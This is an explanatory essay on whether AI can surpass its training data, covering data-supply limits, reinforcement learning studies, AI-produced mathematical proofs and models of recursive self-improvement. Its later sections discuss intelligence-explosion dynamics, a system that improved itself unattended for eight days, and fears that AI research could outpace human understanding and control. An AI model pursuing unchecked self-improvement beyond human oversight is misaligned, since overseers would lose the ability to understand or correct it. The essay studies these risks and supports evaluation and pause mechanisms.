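In 2022, Epoch AI expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than curated collections such as books and papers, and that models could be trained on the same text more than once without much loss. In 2024, it forecast that developers would be using the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The largest training sets then had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in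 just under four years.

Researchers still disagree about how close the limit is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April, cites leading AI researchers who say developers have already exhausted the supply of high-quality human text, but it also repeats Epoch AI's estimate that this will happen between 2026 and 2032. Public records suggest that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, well below the estimated supply of 300 trillion. But several of the largest developers no longer disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

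New human writing is also becoming harder to find. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. The institute found no definitive evidence that text written by models can fully replace human text in pretraining, though mixing the two can speed up training. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

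By Hoffmann's formula, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens could lower its loss by only roughly 0.036 more if it had unlimited human text of the same kind. The equivalent figure for Chinchilla is 0.163. The formula is unreliable this far beyond the models that Hoffmann's team trained, and a model could gain a rare ability with little change in its loss. But the formula suggests that a model could learn most of what it can from such text before the supply ran out. Epoch AI estimates that developers with no more text could still make their models larger, with benefits equal to up to about 100 times more computing power, before progress levelled off.

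### Limits on imitation alone

A model that learned only by imitating text couldn't discover a fact for which people had recorded no evidence. It would tend to repeat mistakes that nearly everyone makes, including specialists, and its progress would slow once developers had used the available text. But it could still surpass the best person in each field, because the result of a vote can be more accurate than any individual voter.

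Denoising and selection mostly give a model answers that someone already knows, so people could in principle anticipate them by asking enough experts. Combinations of knowledge from different specialities are harder to foresee, because a thousand specialities make 499,500 pairs and nobody has checked what each pair would yield. Abreu's experiments suggest that models trained only to imitate make such connections unreliably, especially when they can't write out the steps.

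One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that by 2024 the question of what a model could learn from human text alone had become "academic", because developers were adding other kinds of training. For instance, if they reward a model for winning at chess, training can make it more likely to play a good move that no person has ever played.

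## What reinforcement learning adds to what the data taught

Reinforcement learning often relies on a checker, a program that scores the model's attempts. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the checker can simply return 1 if the model's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. For proofs, researchers use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Nobody needs to have written the program or proof before, because the score depends only on whether the code passes the tests or the logic holds.

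### AlphaZero

The best-known example is AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its developers gave it the rules but no human games. Its network started with random parameters and learned by playing against itself.

For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The program uses these numbers to search the most promising lines of play, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated most probable. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search rated best, and its estimate towards the actual result. The next search starts from better probabilities and estimates, so it can find even better moves.

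In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against the chess program Stockfish and lost 6. It had no human games to copy, so human play can't have limited its skill. The rules of chess imply which moves win, but finding those moves takes an enormous amount of calculation, and self-play is a way of doing it. Self-play can't supply facts that the rules don't determine, such as the number of fish in an unsurveyed lake.

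### When every attempt fails

A checker helps only if some attempts succeed. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training strengthens or weakens each one according to how its score compares with the average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula:

weight = (score − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores + a tiny number)

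The tiny number prevents division by zero. For a group of eight attempts that each score 1 or 0, the weights are as follows.

| Successes out of 8 | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to strengthen | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | none to weaken |

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A proof with one small mistake gets the same score as gibberish. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92 percent chance of failing all eight, and one that solves it once in ten thousand attempts has a 99.9 percent chance.

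AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was, and every game that wasn't drawn gave it a win to learn from. The difficulty of an unsolved mathematics problem doesn't adjust to a model's ability in this way, so a model too weak to solve the problem has no success to learn from.

### Old abilities made reliable

Since this kind of training strengthens things a model already does occasionally, what looks like a new ability may be an old one that was rare. To find out, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

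pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256 = 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Someone who asked it only once would probably conclude that it couldn't solve the problem. If training then raised its success rate to 90 percent, the ability would seem new.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original, or base, models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with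 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate on the first attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem within many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero, because the model now almost always uses the approach that worked on the first problem. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 10.5 to 45 percent, while its average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 96 to 50 percent.

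With so many attempts, a model might sometimes reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working for 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the reinforcement learning methods in use at the time mostly made existing ways of reasoning more likely, and that the trained model's abilities stayed within those of its base model.

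If reinforcement learning generally only made a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do, its results would be fairly easy to foresee. Developers could give the base model each problem several hundred times and note what it occasionally got right. Human data would also still limit what the model could do, though less strictly, because the base model learned from human text.

The argument works only for realistic numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large number of attempts (*k*), even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. By that standard every model can already solve every problem, so "ability" would no longer distinguish one model from another.

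### Training at the edge of competence

Researchers have since found cases in which reinforcement learning gives a model abilities beyond those of its base model. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data. They trained small models of 100 million parameters on invented arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

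On problems of the original length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were much too hard gave no such benefit.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produces true gains only when pretraining has left room for improvement on the task and the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", hard but not out of reach.

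The model also needed some knowledge of the setting. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to one of these settings if examples from it made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, even though they were very simple, but not if they made up only 0.1 percent or were absent.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar requirement when models had to combine two skills. They used questions about fictional people that required a model to join a fact from memory with a new fact in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a company's new editor, and the model had to remember who the editor's business partner was. A model trained to imitate worked examples scored 90 percent on familiar types of question but 18 percent when a question involved a relationship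 it hadn't practised. Reinforcement learning did much better on unfamiliar types, but only if the model had first learned each skill separately. A reward for the right answer seems to help models combine facts, which Abreu's experiments showed they do unreliably when trained only to imitate.

The evidence from tool-using agents is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions required the model to find one fact before it could know what to search for next. On these, the trained model's advantage over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 of 100 problems and the base model 77.

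The trained model gained five problems and lost one. If training made no difference and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would happen 22 percent of the time. The paper attributes the expansion to questions that require searches in sequence, but the trained model also had a net gain of four problems on simpler questions whose two searches didn't depend on each other. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a base model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1 percent success rate fails 64 times in a row about half the time.

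A comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems. On the questions that required searches in sequence, the model trained by reward solved nine that the imitation-trained model didn't, and the reverse happened only once.

Cai and colleagues tried to help models learn from problems on which every attempt fails. They first used 256 attempts per problem to find out which problems a model could barely solve and which it couldn't solve at all. A teacher then wrote solutions to ten problems of each type, the model learned from these, and reinforcement learning followed. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it was half a point lower than for the base models.

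The reward alone doesn't explain this, because the teacher's solutions introduced ways of reasoning that the model lacked. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model could expand a model's abilities.

These results are compatible because they concern problems of different difficulty. When a base model can already solve a problem in a few hundred attempts, reinforcement learning mostly makes success more reliable. If the model can solve only shorter versions of the problem, training on slightly longer ones can teach it to solve longer versions. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing until somebody provides easier problems or a worked solution.

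Making a model more reliable at short steps can also enable it to complete longer tasks, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scores jump. If any mistake ruins a 200-step proof, raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of completing the proof from about one in 1.4 billion to 13 percent. Researchers would see this as a sharpened existing skill if they measured single steps, but as a new ability if they measured whole proofs.

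All these experiments used small models, so they can't establish how far the largest ones have gone beyond their training data. A more direct test is whether AI has found anything that people didn't already know.

### Claimed discoveries in mathematics

An early claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published answers. The researchers had relied on a website that listed a problem as "open" if the site's owner didn't know of a solution.

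AI later solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems in FrontierMath's official run. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher, 97.6 percent, on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results, written largely by a model it has not released. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The published results therefore cover about 9 percent of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent.

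About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error.

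Human checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own area. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the majority that had no Lean proof.

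Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the collection. The check should be easy for some results. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

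In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

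In late October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI checked that the Lean version of the proof addressed the right question, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes their statement that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

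More claims followed in November, including that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extended form of a conjecture from 1859. The proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take 201 days to read at one line a second. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to reduce it to 76,000 lines.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of the 1979 conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checking programs, although no full review by human experts was public at the time.

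This is strong evidence that AI has proved theorems nobody had proved before. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because outsiders can't tell how much of the models' skill came from it rather than from pretraining or longer searches. Independent checks on the Lean proofs make a large-scale mistake unlikely but don't show how much of the reasoning was new.

Some of the reasoning came from people. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August 2026 used recent human ideas without properly citing them. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On his account, the model did more skilled work on the problem than any group of people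 had been willing or able to do.

Other proofs look less familiar. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, said it felt like something written by a person on psychedelics, according to *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The proof has passed Lean's checks, but hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs when Aaronson wrote. This one may have seemed strange to Moshkovitz as much because it was badly written as because its ideas were new.

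### A disputed enzyme

Biologists can't use Lean to check a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, the model got part of the discovery from people. Claude might still have made a useful connection, but the case would be poor evidence that a model can go beyond what people know. Laboratory tests can confirm what an enzyme does, but someone would have to compare the group's findings with what the model added to settle who discovered it.

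### Beyond the data, but not always beyond foresight

Premise 3 is right that human writing doesn't cap a model's skill where a reliable checker exists and the model succeeds often enough to learn. AlphaZero shows this for games, and the verified proofs are strong evidence of it for mathematics. But a language model's training data still affects where reinforcement learning can start. In the experiments by Zhang, Cheng and their colleagues, reinforcement learning extended or combined skills that earlier training had provided, and failed when those skills were missing.

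The premise is less secure for work that no program can score, such as writing a good novel or judging whether a policy is wise. That may be one reason AI became superhuman at solving mathematics problems while remaining poor at writing long texts. Forecasters can expect fast progress where a program can score the work and the base model sometimes succeeds, but they can't tell from this when a particular problem will be solved.

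A system can exceed its data without exceeding what people could foresee. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture in 2009 about the limits of quantum computers. When AI proved it in November 2026, the result was new but the answer wasn't a surprise. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) notes that Aaronson's prediction had been right. People can foresee an achievement once they can name it, which is the reply to Popper's argument about future knowledge.

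People who anticipate a capability can still be wrong about when it will arrive. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson describes a dinner where someone asked him whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis. He told them not to be sure of such things any more, and the next morning he woke to news of Alpöge's proof.

Some results also contradicted what people expected. In October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. If the disproof is right, there may be faster methods that experts had good reason not to look for. Leech and colleagues also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving the result about the zeta function without also proving the Riemann Hypothesis.

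The hardest results to foresee are answers to questions that nobody had asked. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of OpenAI's math problems were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Anyone could have predicted that a model trained to prove theorems would produce some unexpected ones, even though the specific theorems couldn't have been listed beforehand.

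Discoveries of this kind can have practical effects. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that the US government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. The details were still unclear, but he concluded that AI will gain abilities in ways people weren't considering. Cryptographers had designed the new encryption because they expected the old kind to be broken, even if they were wrong that quantum computers would do it.

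## AI that speeds up AI research

The companies that train models to prove theorems also use them to do AI research, and premise 4 relies mainly on this feedback loop. I. J. Good described it in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

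In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, with Althoff and others, argues that an intelligence explosion would not "unquestionably" follow, because ideas may become harder to find. A machine that is twice as good at research makes no faster progress if the next improvement takes twice as much work.

### Good's argument as a model

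Researchers describe this balance with a number called *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software quality here means how much a developer gets out of a fixed set of chips, so doubling it lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips.

1. To double software quality, the total effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
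2. The next doubling starts from that larger total, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last one.
3. But the software is now twice as good, so the AI researchers do twice as much each month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens when *r* is above or below 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

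| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 148 months | 983 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 38 months | 50 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. A forecaster who knew only that *r* was between 0.8 and 1.2 would have to give a range of three to 12 years for ten doublings and four to 82 years for 20.

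At 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would take 55 months in total. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this extreme, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. They call the milder case a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up without extra people or chips.

As in a chaotic system, a small error in one number, *r*, ruins the forecast, and researchers don't know *r* well. One way to estimate it is to compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. But the estimates of software progress they list include 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale and 10 times a year for all stages of training together. If effort triples each year, *r* would be log 2.5/log 3 = 0.83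 with the first estimate and log 10/log 3 = 2.1 with the second. Ten doublings would then take ten years with the first and 19 months with the second.

### What slows the loop

The model assumes that a better system exists as soon as AI researchers have done the thinking, but training that system can take months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability can't become infinite unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose *r* is 1.2 but no doubling can take less than three months. The first ten doublings then take about 40 months instead of 38, but the next ten take 30 instead of 12. Ord adds that capability can still grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

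Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If the parts cost the same, making one ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 percent, and making it free only halves the total. Progress comes in a "growth spurt" that stalls until AI can improve the other part too. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, neither people nor AI can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

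Ideas also need testing, and tests use computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the chips used by a thousand human researchers would have far more ideas than they could test. Economists have tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

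*r* may also be lower with a fixed set of chips than past progress suggests, because new methods have helped large models more than small ones. Some of these methods may have helped only because developers kept building larger models. In elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, makes the broader objection that a system can't keep improving without better hardware and demanding tests in the real world.

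AI companies can use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which loosens this limit, though building data centres takes longer than changing software. Local opposition also led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Fast progress without a runaway

Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. All the times in the table depend on the first doubling taking six months. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, they would all be a tenth as long. Each doubling would still take longer than the last, but at *r* = 0.8 the software would become a thousand times better in about 15 months.

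It is also easy to miss a loop that has begun to amplify itself, because the acceleration can be too small to see at first. At *r* = 1.2, the second doubling takes 5.3 months instead of six, a difference that nobody could detect with present measurements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a similar model, and also points out that rapid progress can occur in a loop that doesn't amplify itself.

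In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and other researchers published a joint warning about rapid progress of this kind. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports their estimate that once AI matches human experts at AI research, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks.

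The group says such an explosion is far from certain. It lists limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs as possible obstacles, largely the same ones described above. Its practical argument holds even if an explosion is unlikely. Governments might have no time to respond once one started, so they would need independent evaluators and a way to pause AI research beforehand. Some of its members work at the companies concerned and have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, which makes the warning more informative but also harder to check.

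### How much research AI already does

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The index measures share of work, not speed. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

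Other measures are more impressive but less reliable. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company's staff also estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, taking that estimate literally would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including in meetings. The essay calls this very unlikely.

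By October 2026, staff using the best internal model estimated the gain at about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 found that AI had made research across the company significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR later estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled.

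The two findings can both be right. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, as METR guesses, progress would have run at 1.2 without the additional help from AI, so that help made it about 1.7 times as fast. But the findings may still have different implications for Anthropic's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

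METR's own figure is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but causes other than AI's help remain possible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that an earlier acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, a method people developed.

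In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's redactions to METR's report. He says revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show others how to go faster. He also says it's hard to tell exactly how much AI is helping.

### Assistants and independent researchers

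People at Anthropic still use AI mostly as an assistant. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more directly whether agents can do independent research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the experiment distinguishes building what a study needs from producing a study that experts accept, which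 a count of code would not do.

Good's loop closes only if each improved system is better at making the next improvement. An AI could do good research by itself without meeting that condition. On OpenAI's RSI Index (for recursive self-improvement), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 41.7. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) explains that the index measures how well a model can take part in AI research, through tasks such as running experiments and speeding up programs for chips. It doesn't measure whether the improvements build on each other.

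The same article describes AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. These versions also did better on tasks the system hadn't seen, but nobody showed that a later version was better than an earlier one at producing improvements. Wen (2026) surveys the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, though only in limited settings. No study establishes that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

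### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three quantities:

- *r*, which they take to be 1;
- the gain in capability from better software, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time software becomes 2.7 times as efficient;
- the gain in research effort from each extra point on the index.

The product is the *g* of the microphone example, and it has to be more than 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. Each point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

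Nobody has measured the actual gain, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. They compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. The two models are 16 points apart, so a fourfold increase is about 9 percent per point, which makes *g* about 0.56. By the formula for a positive loop, 1/(1 − *g*), a loop of this strength would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast, with no further acceleration. A twofold acceleration like the one METR found is therefore compatible with a loop well short of a runaway.

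Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 0.56 would have to increase only 1.8-fold. Much of the difference could come from how much one trusts people's reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the same calculation with those figures.

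| Gain in research productivity over 16 index points | Strength of the loop (*g*) | How many times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 |

Even if employees really did become four times as productive, research effort would grow by less, because people are only one of its inputs. If their work counts for a third of the total and chips for the rest, research effort would rise to only about 1.6 times its previous level. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger, which is within Naam's range.

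These are averages since early 2025, and the loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam published his estimate in September 2026, before METR reported on unreleased Anthropic models. Including those models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

A gain of 15 percent a point means research productivity doubles about every 4.5 points. If companies published how productive each new model made their research, outsiders could check whether productivity was doubling at that rate. A calculation for one company could still miss part of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold even if no single company has.

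### The same abilities sooner

Premise 5 is that feedback will produce new kinds of ability, not just faster progress in familiar ones. The *r* model can't support this, because it describes AI with a single number that goes up.

The best argument against the premise starts from how AI researchers define better software. Cunningham and colleagues define it by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By 2026, reaching the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, took about a 700th of the computing power it originally took. This kind of progress reduces the computing power needed for an existing level of ability.

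The same is true at the frontier if models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. If an AI researcher discovers how to reach a loss of 1.81 with less compute, people get a model they would otherwise have built later with more chips. Some of its abilities may surprise everyone, but no more than if it had been built later.

The research AI currently does best also tends to be of this kind. Huxiu reports that on AI4AI-Bench, a test of AI research, most agents never changed the core learning algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues expect any self-sustaining acceleration to begin in fields where a computer can check the work, such as software, games and mathematics, and people can name those fields in advance.

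### New kinds of ability

The best argument for the premise is that research sometimes produces new methods as well as making existing ones cheaper. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed that method without a self-improving AI. A very large AI workforce could find many more such methods, and it might try approaches that people don't, as the evolutionary algorithm did when it made a radio out of a clock circuit's transistors.

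Human researchers write code and choose settings, and training then adjusts a network's parameters. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* raises the possibility that an AI could learn to write the parameters directly, and cites an MIT study suggesting that this is possible. People who examined such a network would have no training examples from which to guess what it had learned. However, this is an early result, and networks produced this way wouldn't necessarily have new kinds of abilities.

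Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that a system good only at improving benchmark scores might find a method that lets models learn from very few examples while people are using them. Progress in a few narrow fields could then quickly spread to many others. But the economists have already described this ability, so the surprise would mainly be when it arrived.

Uneven acceleration could also change the order in which abilities arrive. People may have foreseen both superhuman code-breaking and AI that can defend a hospital's computers, but planned on having them at the same time. If research speeds up only the first, they will face code-breaking without the defense, a situation they hadn't prepared for.

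On present evidence, the argument that AI will bring the same abilities sooner is stronger than the argument that it will bring new kinds of ability. Researchers can observe AI making known work faster and cheaper, while the second argument relies on methods that nobody has yet found. But faster research would also bring any new methods sooner. Suppose one appears for every 40 points of progress on the index. Doubling the pace from 14 to 28 points a year would double the number of surprises per year and cut the time before forecasters' old trend fails from nearly three years to less than a year and a half.

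### Less time to notice

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the fear that AI will transform civilisation "faster than humanity can understand or control". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Both claims could be true even if humans could foresee each individual discovery.

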